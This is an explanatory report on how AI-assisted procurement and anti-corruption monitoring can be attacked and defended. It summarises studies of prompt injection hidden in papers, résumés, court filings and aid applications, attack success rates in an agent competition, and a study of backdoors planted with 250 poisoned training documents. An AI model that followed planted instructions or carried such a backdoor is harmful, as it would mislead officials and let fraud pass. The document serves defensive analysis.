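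Tests of hidden instructions gave mixed results. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) added one to 1,441 papers, and the average rating rose by only about 0.35, to 7.21. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), the instructions clearly changed most models' ratings but had little effect on a few. Even without manipulation, the models rated papers much more favourably than human reviewers did. An authority should check for the same leniency before it worries about attacks, because a model that approves nearly everything can let fraud through without hidden instructions.

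The best evidence on how common hidden text is comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from a recruitment company's systems and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text listed skills, experience or phrases from the job advert and contained no instruction. Applicants were doing this in 2019, before language models were commonly used for screening, presumably to deceive keyword searches.

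People have also hidden instructions to AI in court filings. Lawyers in Brazil used white text in a petition to instruct the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that the system flagged and blocked the command, and Mondaq reports that the court fined two lawyers. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in his filings for AI to agree with him. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings.

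As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of prompt injection in a public tender. This is only weakly reassuring, because the other cases came to light when somebody looked at the underlying text, and a successful attack on a tender would produce a summary that looks normal. Bidders also have more money at stake than most job applicants. However, a bidder who plants an instruction leaves written evidence in a file that the authority will keep for years.

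### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which participants attacked 13 leading models from late 2025 while the models did tasks such as sorting email or fixing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

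The attackers had unusually good information, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates are per attempt, and even at 0.5%, 200 attempts would produce one success on average. A bidder may only be able to submit one file per tender, but if the authority uses a commercial model, the bidder can buy access to the same model and practise in private. The rates may not hold for newer models. The competition's latest round was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

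*INFUSE* (2026) found higher success rates than the competition did, with an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeding as judged by a language model and 15.4% according to a rule-based check. It included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the higher rates aren't evidence that models have become more vulnerable to attack.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested a task closer to risk scoring, because the model had to produce a number. The test added an instruction to exam essays that the model graded on a 27-point scale. Scores rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least two points. The grading prompt had no protection, so the results indicate the risk to an authority that takes no precautions.

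### A test in a municipal aid office

Cisneros-González and colleagues built an assistant for officials who process aid applications, using the real rules of three municipal schemes. The assistant, which was never in live use, summarised each file, checked the requirements, sent the file to a department and suggested whether the applicant was eligible. The researchers ran 3,000 attacks on four models by planting text in places an applicant controls, such as free-text fields and attachments. The official fields always contained the correct values.

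The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The filter was a simple program that screened the applicant's text before the model read it.

| Attacker's aim | No defence | Filter | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Extract the office's internal rules | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 8% | 5% |
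| Have unmet requirements marked as met | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Obtain an undeserved eligibility proposal | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| All aims | 15.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Each aim was tested only 100 times per column, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The filter worked well against commands, such as an order to archive the file, because these look out of place in an application. It had no measurable effect on false summaries, most of which occurred when the model copied a plausible but wrong income figure from an attachment instead of using the one in the official form. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that the defences fail here because none of them checks where a value came from. They call this a hypothesis, since few of these attacks succeeded and the automated judge somewhat overcounted the successes.

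The full set of defences also reduced the share of honest files that the assistant handled entirely correctly from 80.5% to 59.0%. The drop came from a technique that inserts markers between the words of the applicant's text to show that it is untrusted. The markers evidently made the text harder for the models to read.

Whether combining all the defences is worthwhile depends on how many applicants cheat. If 10 of 1,000 files contained an attack, roughly the rate in the résumés, one or two attacks would succeed without any defence. Combining all the defences would prevent most of those but mishandle about 213 more honest files. The filter alone would prevent about one attack, with no measured increase in mishandled honest files, so it is the better choice at that rate.

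These percentages might not hold against a determined attacker. The municipal test used a fixed set of attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past several defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

### Searching for hidden text

Filters that look for suspicious wording did badly on real résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three general detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two detectors found only five and seven of the 100. The third found 87, but it flagged nearly every résumé, so its precision was 0.9%. A hidden list of skills is worded like any other, so a filter can't detect it from the wording.

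Comparing what a person would see on the page with what the software extracts worked much better. Zhang and colleagues built one detector that looks for tiny or camouflaged type, with a precision of about 86%, and another that compares an image of the page with the extracted text, with a precision of about 93%. Their recall is less certain. A manual check of 100 résumés that both detectors had passed found no hidden text, but up to about 3% of all the résumés that passed could still contain some, which would be more cases than the detectors found.

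*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines filters for hidden text with a marked-off section for the applicant's words, and the model is instructed not to follow any instructions in that section. Its detection had a recall of 94.4% with no false alarms, but Barach wrote the benchmark himself.

An authority could avoid hidden text by giving the model only what is visible on the page. However, attacks in the municipal test succeeded more often through visible free-text fields (12.5%) than through hidden text and metadata (4.7%). Removing hidden text is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to put their instructions where an official might see them.

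### The 250-document study

A prompt injection affects the model's answer about the file that contains it, while a backdoor planted during training could affect its answers about every later file that contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant a backdoor, which would make large models very hard to poison.

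*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made of a normal passage, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

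The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. This would be of little use to a bidder, because an official would notice a garbled summary and probably read the file. In further experiments, the researchers planted a switch from English to German and, during fine-tuning (later training for a specific purpose), made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor that changed the language. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and they did not plant a backdoor that made a model overlook corruption.

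The fine-tuning result is more relevant to authorities that train models on past tenders, as the trading centre in Hefei did, because bidders wrote part of that material. A busy firm could submit 250 documents in a few years. The model would still have to learn a favourable response to the firm's trigger, and bids don't usually include the evaluators' decision. An insider who writes the summaries or labels used for training could add that response. Measuring poisoned documents as a percentage of the archive would falsely reassure the authority in either case.

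### Generated invoices and photographs

Generative models also make false evidence easier to produce. A contractor who wanted to bill for undelivered asphalt once needed a forger or a cooperative supplier. Software can now generate the invoice, the delivery note and a picture of the finished road, with matching dates and quantities. Auditors therefore have less reason to trust a file just because its documents agree with one another.

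In a Polish road maintenance tender, the contractor Exdrog had to explain an abnormally low price. Its 280-page explanation, partly written by AI, cited tax documents that did not exist, according to Global Construction Review. Competitors noticed and appealed, and the National Appeals Chamber excluded the bid. The Chamber considered it an oversight rather than deliberate fraud, but checking whether the cited documents exist would also expose a forger who had invented them. Exdrog's competitors had a reason to check, whereas in a rigged tender the other bidders may belong to the cartel and keep quiet.

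An authority could instead use software that estimates whether a model generated a document or picture. As with the attendance checks in India, false alarms could outnumber the forgeries it catches if most invoices are genuine. Before relying on such software, the authority should have someone other than the vendor test it on the kind of scans and compressed photographs the authority receives, and measure how often it misses a forgery and how often it flags a genuine document.

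Even a perfect detector of AI-generated documents would show only how a document was made. An honest small firm may use AI to write an invoice for a real delivery, while a dishonest contractor can submit a genuine photograph of a different road, much as supervisors in India reused real attendance photographs. The supplier's tax records or a site visit would be better evidence that the work took place.

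### Floods of complaints

Complaints are valuable to investigators because they come from outside the purchasing office, but generative models make them easy to produce in bulk. In Ecuador, participants can comment on a tender before the contract is signed. For *A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (Torres, Riofrío and colleagues, 2026), three people read 5,005 of these comments and classified 143 (about 3%) as accusations of irregular conduct. A model trained to find such accusations had a recall of 91% and a precision of 84%. Earlier attempts with language models found most accusations but raised far too many false alarms.

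The model detects accusatory language but can't verify accusations, so a fabricated complaint that uses the right words would pass. Suppose an office receives 150 genuine accusations a year and spends 600 hours on them, or four hours each. If a cartel sent in 1,500 false ones, the office would need another 6,000 hours to investigate them, nearly four years of work for one person, and only one accusation in 11 would be genuine. The cartel would benefit even if investigators dismissed every false complaint.

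Software can group near-identical complaints, but a language model can word each one differently. Requiring proof of identity would slow a flood of fake complaints, but it would also deter whistleblowers who fear for their jobs. Investigators could start with complaints that contain facts they can check, such as a payment date, and read a random sample of the rest so that a vague but honest complaint still has a chance of being read. The number of complaints against a firm should not raise its risk score, because rivals could then raise the score by filing more complaints.

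### Limiting what the model can affect

Since no filter is reliable, an authority should design the system so that a deceived model does little damage. One way is to have the model fill in fixed fields, such as the price, deadline and company number, and have ordinary software calculate the risk score from them. A date field can be set to reject a paragraph of praise, but it would still accept a false date in the correct format.

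The next step is to compare the extracted values with other records. Cisneros-González and colleagues recommend checking every figure in a summary against the official form, but they have not tested this. In their experiment, the form was always correct. A real bidder may fill in both the form and the attachment, and the check would miss a false figure that appeared in both. The comparison needs a source that the bidder doesn't control, such as the tax authority, the company register or the bank that issued a guarantee. But no register records whether a technical requirement is reasonable or a low price is plausible, and an authority would most want a language model's help with those judgements.

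The model that reads bidders' files should also have no power to act on them. Mondaq warns that an assistant with access to files and email could be made to send out confidential data. A model that can only return text to a separate program can't email anyone, change a payment or alter a score. A model also can't leak rules it was never given, but the municipal assistant's instructions contained the office's internal rules. These limits don't stop a false summary from misleading the official who reads it.

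Human review helps most when officials read the original documents. According to Cisneros-González and colleagues, studies disagree about how readily public officials defer to automated advice, so it is unclear whether they would catch a false summary or accept it. Reading only flagged files is a larger problem, because a planted instruction may have prevented a file from being flagged. Officials should also read a random sample of unflagged files. If 100 of 10,000 unflagged files contained planted text, a 5% sample would include about five of them, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to protect any particular tender.

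*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes converting every application to a standard format and recording any attempted injection as part of the evaluation. This record is useful because white text addressed to an AI reviewer has few innocent explanations. But an official should review it before excluding anyone, because detectors can raise false alerts. Zhang and colleagues checked alerts raised by only the first of the two résumé detectors and found that 40% were false, often because of decorative text or watermark fragments.

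## Insiders and suppliers who control the system

An administrator of the monitoring system knows what a change to it will do, while a bidder who hides an instruction in a file can't be sure how the software will react. By changing one setting, an administrator can keep a contract away from the auditors without falsifying any record about it. The training data also stay clean, so a search for false labels would find nothing. The EU AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits administrators badly, because they have valid passwords and permission to use them.

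### Settings that decide who gets audited

Each of these changes can also have an honest purpose, which makes the corrupt version hard to recognise:

| Setting | Honest reason to change it | Corrupt use |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Staff can't keep up with the alerts | The road job scores 75, so the threshold goes up to 76 |
| Exclusion list | A separate inspectorate handles defence contracts | The favoured firm joins the list |
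| Indicator definition | The old bid count ignored bids with trivial errors | Bids that the office rejected now count, so a tender with one valid bid no longer looks like a single-bidder tender |
| Alert queue | Urgent cases should go first | The road job stays in 301st place in a year with 300 audits |
| Audit assignment | One auditor knows the region well | The file goes to a friend of the firm |
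| Log | Old entries take up storage | The entry that records one of the other changes disappears |

Some of these changes make the system look better. Suppose the administrator of the authority with 10,000 contracts raises the threshold from 60 to 70, and flagged contracts fall from 300 to 150, of which 75 are rigged. Precision rises from 40% to 50%, and the auditors have half as much work. The audit files don't show that recall has dropped from 60% to 37.5%.

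An exclusion list is even harder to detect from the results. If the favoured firm holds four of the 120 rigged contracts that the system would have flagged, and the auditors examine four clean ones instead, precision falls only from 40% to 38.7%, which could easily be due to chance. To find the manipulation, the authority would have to read the list and ask who added each name.

Control over audit assignments matters most when only a few auditors are corrupt. If one auditor in ten takes bribes, random assignment gives the road job to a corrupt one 10% of the time, while an administrator who controls the assignments can do so every time.

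### What a leaked threshold is worth

Insiders can also help a firm without changing anything. The earlier firm gains €200,000 by escaping an audit and pays €10,000 for each point it takes off its score. Suppose its contract scores 75 and it believes that every threshold from 40 to 70 is equally likely. Once the score is below 70, each further point it removes raises its chance of escape by about three percentage points, worth roughly €6,500. That is less than the point costs, so the firm does nothing and the authority flags the contract.

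If an insider reveals that the threshold is 60, the firm can safely spend €160,000 on a score of 59. That leaves €40,000, so the firm could pay the insider any amount below that and still gain.

A copy of the model is even more useful, as the bank experiments showed, but the insider may not need to take one. Anyone who can run the live system can score a draft bid, tell the firm the result and wait for a better draft. A log that records only changes would not show this, so the authority should also log who requested each score and when. Any score calculated before the bidding deadline would then need an explanation.

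### Albania's Diella

Albania's Diella raises the question of who controls such a system. Diella started as a chatbot in January 2025, and in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" that was meant to take part in public procurement. The National Agency for the Information Society, AKSHI, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. AKSHI also manages the state's digital infrastructure, according to *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, Antena 3's summary of a New York Times report.

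In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Prosecutors accused them of working with criminal intermediaries and members of the police to control tenders, according to Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). Businessmen close to the agency are also accused. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

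Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, says men seized him in August 2025 and threatened to kill him unless his company withdrew its complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. 24 Ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* retells his account from an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP. Prosecutors suspect that the group behind the tender scheme organised the kidnapping. They also suspect the two officials of favouring companies through unlawful tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

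No court has established any of this. By July 2026 the former director was one of eight defendants, and the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) cited OCCRP's finding that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused.

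Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reported in September 2026 that there was no sign of anyone using the platform for wrongdoing. This is weak evidence that the system is safe, because it had handled hardly any procurement work. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been written.

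The plans have since grown. On 17 November 2026, the public broadcaster RTSH reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in procurement (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Rama said that work on the new electronic procurement system was about to begin and that Diella would oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*), although people are still to make the decisions.

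Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked in The New York Times whether Diella's makers could have set its algorithms to pass dubious contracts or to give the government unreliable data, according to Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026). Nobody has produced evidence that they did. But the concern applies even if the two officials are innocent, because their successors will have the same access.

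Responsibility for the system is also unclear. Under a decree of 19 September 2025, Rama "assumes responsibility" for Diella's establishment and functioning, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, but El País reports that the government never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional. It did say that using a technological tool can't create or transfer public powers, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*. On that reasoning, an official must still answer for each decision, and the system's records need to identify that official.

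Rama has promised that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). This improves on a procedure that takes place entirely inside the software. But bidders will see only the pages the operator shows them, so they also need a way to tell whether anyone has changed those pages.

### A log that exposes later changes

A hash-chained log can provide this. A hash function H turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a small edit gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. The log calculates a hash for each new record from the record itself and the hash before it:

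h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work out by hand. A toy function shows the principle. Let H be the last three digits of 17 × h(i−1) + the score in record i, and let the chain start from h(0) = 500. The system logs three scores:

1. The road job scores 75. 17 × 500 + 75 = 8,575, so h(1) = 575.
2. A clinic scores 42. 17 × 575 + 42 = 9,817, so h(2) = 817.
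3. A school scores 88. 17 × 817 + 88 = 13,977, so h(3) = 977.

An administrator later changes the road job's score from 75 to 59, just below the threshold of 60. If the old hashes stay in place, anyone who repeats the first calculation gets 559 instead of 575 and knows that something is wrong. A careful administrator would therefore recalculate the whole chain:

| Record | Original score | Original hash | Score after tampering | Recalculated hash |
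|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road job | 75 | 575 | 59 | 559 |
| Clinic | 42 | 817 | 42 | 545 |
| School | 88 | 977 | 88 | 353 |

The new chain is consistent, so the change can't be detected from the database alone. But if another institution received the hash 977 on the day the school's score entered the log, it can compare that number with 353 and see that the history has changed. With the toy function, the administrator could work out which other score to alter to get back to 977. A real hash function is designed to make that infeasible.

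The chain does not help if the record was false from the start. Like a staged attendance record, the log would be authentic but untrue. If the administrator had entered 59 for the road job on the first day, the hashes would have been 559, 545 and 353 all along, and every later check would have passed.

The same limit applies to what prosecutors allege in Albania. The log will accurately record unlawful criteria that an official writes into a tender, or a threatened company's withdrawal of its appeal. Indicators may miss this kind of rigging too. Rama pointed out that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU, but a rival that bids, appeals and then withdraws the appeal under threat still counts as a second bidder.

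### Who keeps the hashes

The outside institution that keeps the logs should not answer to the people whose actions they record. A national audit office or a court would be reasonable. AKSHI is under the Prime Minister's authority, according to Tirana Times, so another office under that authority would be a weak custodian of its logs.

How often the custodian receives a hash determines how long an insider has to rewrite the log. If the system sends a hash every midnight, an administrator has 15 hours to alter an entry made at nine in the morning. Hourly hashes cut this to an hour at most and also narrow down where a later change began.

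But a single hash can't restore the original record. The custodian needs a copy of the log to do that, and the log may contain personal data and details of investigations. An authority could send hashes every hour and encrypted copies every night, while a third body holds the key. This costs more, but without a copy the auditors might learn that somebody altered the road job's file and never find out its original contents.

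Someone also has to compare the daily hashes with the logs. Unchecked hashes may deter some administrators from tampering, but they don't expose it. The Indian state auditor's call for "tamper-proof" logs is therefore slightly optimistic, because hashes only make tampering evident to people who check. An administrator with enough access can also switch the logging off, so the custodian should treat a missing hash as an incident.

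### Two signatures

Logs help to find a corrupt change after it is made, while separation of duties is meant to prevent it by ensuring that no single person controls every step. The person who writes a change to the model should not approve it, the person who sets scores should not assign audits, and the database administrator should not administer the database's log. The software can block changes to thresholds, exclusion lists, indicators and the model itself until a second person approves them.

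Requiring a second person to approve changes gives more protection if the software picks that person at random than if the employee proposing the change does. Suppose ten employees may approve changes. One is corrupt, and each of the other nine has a 5% chance of being willing to help. If the corrupt employee can pick the co-signer and knows whom to ask, the chance that at least one of the nine will agree is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If the software picks the co-signer at random, the chance that the person picked will agree is 5%.

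Choosing people by lottery does not help if all the candidates take orders from the same corrupt manager. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors accuse both the director and the deputy director. If the accusations are true, requiring both their signatures would have given no protection. The second signature on important changes should therefore come from another institution.

The co-signer also needs more than the code to judge a change. The authority can rerun last year's 10,000 contracts under the old and new settings and list every contract that gains or loses a flag. Adding a name to the exclusion list would remove the flags from four contracts, all belonging to one firm. The higher threshold would remove the flags from 150, and the audit files would show that 45 of those contracts were rigged. This test would miss a change made for a firm that had no contracts last year, so the co-signer should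 still ask what the change is for.

Requiring two signatures slows down urgent repairs. If a faulty update flags every contract in the country, staff shouldn't have to wait until Monday for the second signature. The authority could let one person make an emergency change that expires after 24 hours unless someone else approves it. It should count how often this happens, to check that staff aren't using the exception as their normal procedure.

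A small agency with two IT employees can't spread six duties between them, but it could borrow a co-signer from the audit office for a few hours a month, which is much cheaper than hiring one.

### Bought-in models and data feeds

A supplier can make many of the same changes remotely, through an update that the authority installs itself. Even a thorough acceptance test covers only the version tested. An authority that holds the model as a file can calculate the file's hash when it approves a version, then check regularly that the running version has the same hash. This reveals a later substitution, but not a blind spot that was already in the approved version.

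The method doesn't work when the model runs on the supplier's computers, as commercial language models often do. The authority never sees the file, and the supplier may replace the model for good reasons. The authority can instead submit a fixed set of old tenders every week and investigate if the answers change. It should keep the set secret so that a dishonest supplier can't make sure those tenders always come out right. Language models' answers normally vary somewhat, so the test will detect a large change more reliably than one that makes the model overlook a single firm.

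The contract should allow the authority to refuse an update, return to an earlier version, and have independent experts test the system without the supplier's permission. It should also require the supplier to disclose whether it sells to companies that bid for public contracts. A supplier that screens tenders for the government and advises bidders on how to win them has a conflict of interest, even if it does both jobs honestly.

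An authority should be as suspicious of its data feeds as of its models. Suppose it buys a list of company directors to find bidders with a director in common. If the feed breaks down and the software treats a blank field as "no shared directors", every cartel that relies on a common director becomes a little harder to detect, without any warning. A supplier could do the same for one cartel by deleting one director's name. The software should therefore distinguish "none found" from "no data" and report how many records arrived each day. That would reveal the breakdown, but somebody would have to compare a sample with the official register to find the single deletion.

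Such comparisons assume that the two sources are independent. Rama's plan would give each business a virtual file in Diella that draws on more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates. That would save honest firms much work and make forged certificates much less useful. But if one agency manages the connections to all 40 registers, somebody with enough access there could alter what several of them appear to show, and the false entries would agree with one another. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation quoted by 24 Ore, thinks the main question is who controls the data and who guarantees their integrity. The audit office could partly address this by sampling firms and obtaining their records directly from the tax authority and the company register, bypassing the shared connection.

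## What makes a monitoring system robust

An authority can test whether a monitoring system is robust if it defines robustness as keeping recall and false positives within stated limits against an attacker with a stated budget, access and knowledge. Security researchers describe attackers in a similar way. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea et al., 2018) specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the data and model, and how many false records the attacker can add. Logs, second signatures and independent data sources make tampering harder, but no one can check a supplier's claim that a system is robust just because it has them.

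### Writing and testing the claim

The authority with 10,000 contracts might set these two requirements:

| | Against a bidder | Against an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Own bid and allies' bids | Verdicts in one region |
| Knowledge | The indicators, but not their weights | The same |
| Budget | €40,000 per contract | 24 false labels in a year |
| Limits that must hold | At least 50% of rigged contracts flagged, at most 200 clean ones flagged | The same, plus at least 40% of rigged contracts flagged in every region |

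Whether the system passes can depend on the attacker's budget. In the earlier example, the authority flagged contracts that scored 60 or more, and a firm could lower its score for €10,000 a point. A firm with €40,000 can lower its score by four points. If 15 of the 120 flagged rigged contracts score between 60 and 63, those 15 escape flagging, recall falls from 60% to 52.5%, and the system passes. When firms were willing to spend up to €200,000, 70 contracts escaped and recall fell to 25%, so the system would fail.

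The regional limit is needed because a targeted attack may barely affect the national figures. Suppose the bribed inspector's region has 50 rigged contracts, of which an unpoisoned model flags 30. The poisoned model flags only 12 contracts there, six of them rigged. The authority uses the 48 freed audits in other regions, where it finds another 12 rigged contracts. Nationally, it now flags 108 of 200 rigged contracts (54%) and 192 clean ones. These results are within both national limits, even though recall in the inspector's region has fallen from 60% to 12%.

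To test the second requirement, the authority can start with labels that a second team has verified. Testers who did not build the model then falsify 24 labels of their choice in one region, and the authority retrains the model and scores contracts with known ground truth. The testers repeat this with other choices of labels, and the authority reports the worst result rather than the average. A pass shows only that these testers could not break the system, so it is stronger evidence if they were skilled and had plenty of time.

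The test set also has to be large enough. If it contains 50 rigged contracts and the model flags 30, the measured recall is 60%, but the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 120 rigged contracts and the same measured recall, the range narrows to about 51–69%, just enough to support a claim that recall is at least 50%.

A new model can be highly accurate on the authority's past labels and still have very poor robustness. The authority finds 120 rigged contracts a year, but the 80 that the old model missed are not in the files, so testing a new model on those files would not penalize it for missing them too. The test would also count any false verdicts in the files as correct, and the firms involved had not yet adapted to the new model. Finding 120 rigged contracts through random audits would take about 6,000 audits, because only 2% of contracts are rigged. The authority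 can't afford that many, so it has to combine fewer random audits with other checks.

### Random audits

Random audits can catch evasion, input falsification and the effects of poisoning, even if nobody has thought of the method used, because a firm that has learned how to get a low risk score is as likely to be selected as any other firm.

If a share p of contracts is secretly rigged and the authority audits n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

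1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a rate of 5%, each audit has a 95% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that 59 audits all find nothing is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Doing 59 audits therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At a rate of 1%, reaching the same chance takes 299 audits, nearly the authority's whole capacity. As a rule of thumb, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the rate.

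Sampling by region or office helps because hidden cases tend to cluster. Suppose one region has 1,000 of the country's 10,000 contracts, 5% of the region's contracts are rigged but unflagged, and there are no hidden cases elsewhere. The national rate is then 0.5%, and 59 audits drawn from the whole country have only a 26% chance of finding a hidden case. The same number of audits within the region has a 95% chance. The authority can't do 59 audits in each of ten regions, but it can pick one or two regions at random each year to audit closely. It should also give every office a minimum number of audits, because an office that handles 2% of contracts would otherwise receive none of the 59 national audits in about 30% of years.

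The formula assumes that auditors recognise a rigged contract and report it. If 5% of contracts are rigged and auditors report only half of the rigged ones they open, the authority needs 119 audits instead of 59. If the auditors depend on the people they inspect, the share they report may be close to zero, as it was for many of the polluting plants in Gujarat, and extra audits would then be useless. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) studies a reform that assigned municipal auditors at random instead of letting local politicians appoint them, and finds that it cut the connections between auditors and mayors.

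The lottery needs protection too. Someone outside the monitoring team should draw the contracts, and the draw should include contracts on the system's exclusion list. Otherwise an administrator could shield a firm by leaving it out.

Random audits find few rigged contracts when corruption is rare. If the authority moves 60 of its 300 audits from flagged contracts to random ones, it could miss as many as 24 rigged contracts it would otherwise have caught, and it can expect to find about one in their place. The other 59 or so random audits would examine clean contracts and cost honest firms €5,000 each in staff time, almost €300,000 in total.

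Audits can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found that audits in Chile led public bodies to use fewer auctions and reduced competition between suppliers. Auctions have more steps to inspect than comparable direct contracts, so auditors made more than twice as many checks on them and detected twice as many infractions. Random selection alone would not solve this, so the authority should also make sure that choosing an open procedure doesn't expose an office to more penalties for minor mistakes.

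### What Brazil's audit lotteries showed

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began using a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. It held a separate lottery for each state and excluded cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. The CGU, an independent federal agency, sent 10 to 15 auditors to each selected municipality, usually for a couple of weeks.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, used the results to train a model that predicts severe corruption from municipal budgets. The lotteries gave them labels that did not depend on where somebody already suspected corruption, which is what the authority with 300 flagged contracts lacks. They then simulated what would have happened if the CGU had used its average of 203 audits a year on the municipalities with the highest risk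 scores:

| | Random audits | Highest risk scores | Highest scores within each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that find corruption | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Corrupt municipalities found per year | 95 | 174 | 170 |
| Chance that a corrupt municipality is audited in a year | 3.65% | 6.71% | 6.55% |

The last column shows the results of auditing the same share of municipalities under each of the five main parties' mayors. Without this adjustment, some parties' municipalities would be audited at a higher rate than others. Political neutrality would reduce detections by only about four a year.

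In the published version of their study, Ash and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that targeting could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits. This is good evidence that budgets contain useful signs of corruption, but nobody carried out the targeted audits, and the mayors in the data had no reason to hide corruption from the model.

Even without manipulation, measured accuracy depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. In the online appendix, Ash and colleagues report a recall of 56% and a precision of 72%, which works out to an accuracy of 72%. The data cover several years per municipality, so the model could train on one year and be tested on another from the same place. When the researchers kept all years of a municipality on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 62.5%, compared with 58% for always answering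 "not corrupt". However, an earlier check found that the gains from targeting held up under the stricter split, so the model may be better at picking out the worst cases than at classifying all of them.

Ash and colleagues expect local officials to manipulate their accounts after the first round of targeting, and the model's errors would then favour the savvier mayors. They note that the manipulation-proof method tested in Kenya would not suit this setting, because it requires knowing how much it costs to disguise or replace different kinds of corruption.

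Ash and colleagues' model estimated less corruption in municipalities in the years after audits had found corruption there. Officials may have become more honest, or they may have switched to forms of corruption that the model doesn't detect. The estimates alone can't show whether corruption actually fell, and Ash and colleagues say they can't rule out the second explanation.

They therefore recommend keeping some random audits permanently, so that a mayor with a low risk score still has reason to fear an audit and the model gets new labels from places it would not have selected. In Brazil, replacing 20 of the 203 targeted audits with random ones would lose only about eight detections a year, because nearly half of the random audits find corruption. The loss would be much larger for the procurement authority, where only one random audit in 50 does.

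Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, trained their models on Pakistani income tax returns from years when audits were completely random. Their method ranks taxpayers by the money an audit would recover immediately, its effect on later tax payments and its cost. A tax authority that stopped random audits altogether would get no new data of this kind.

### Discarding records with large errors

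Random audits can expose false labels after they have caused harm. Another approach is to design the training process to tolerate some false labels. Jagielski and colleagues developed a method called TRIM that does this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of indicators. TRIM fits a model, measures its error on each record, and refits it using only the records with the smallest errors. It repeats these steps until the selection of records stops changing.

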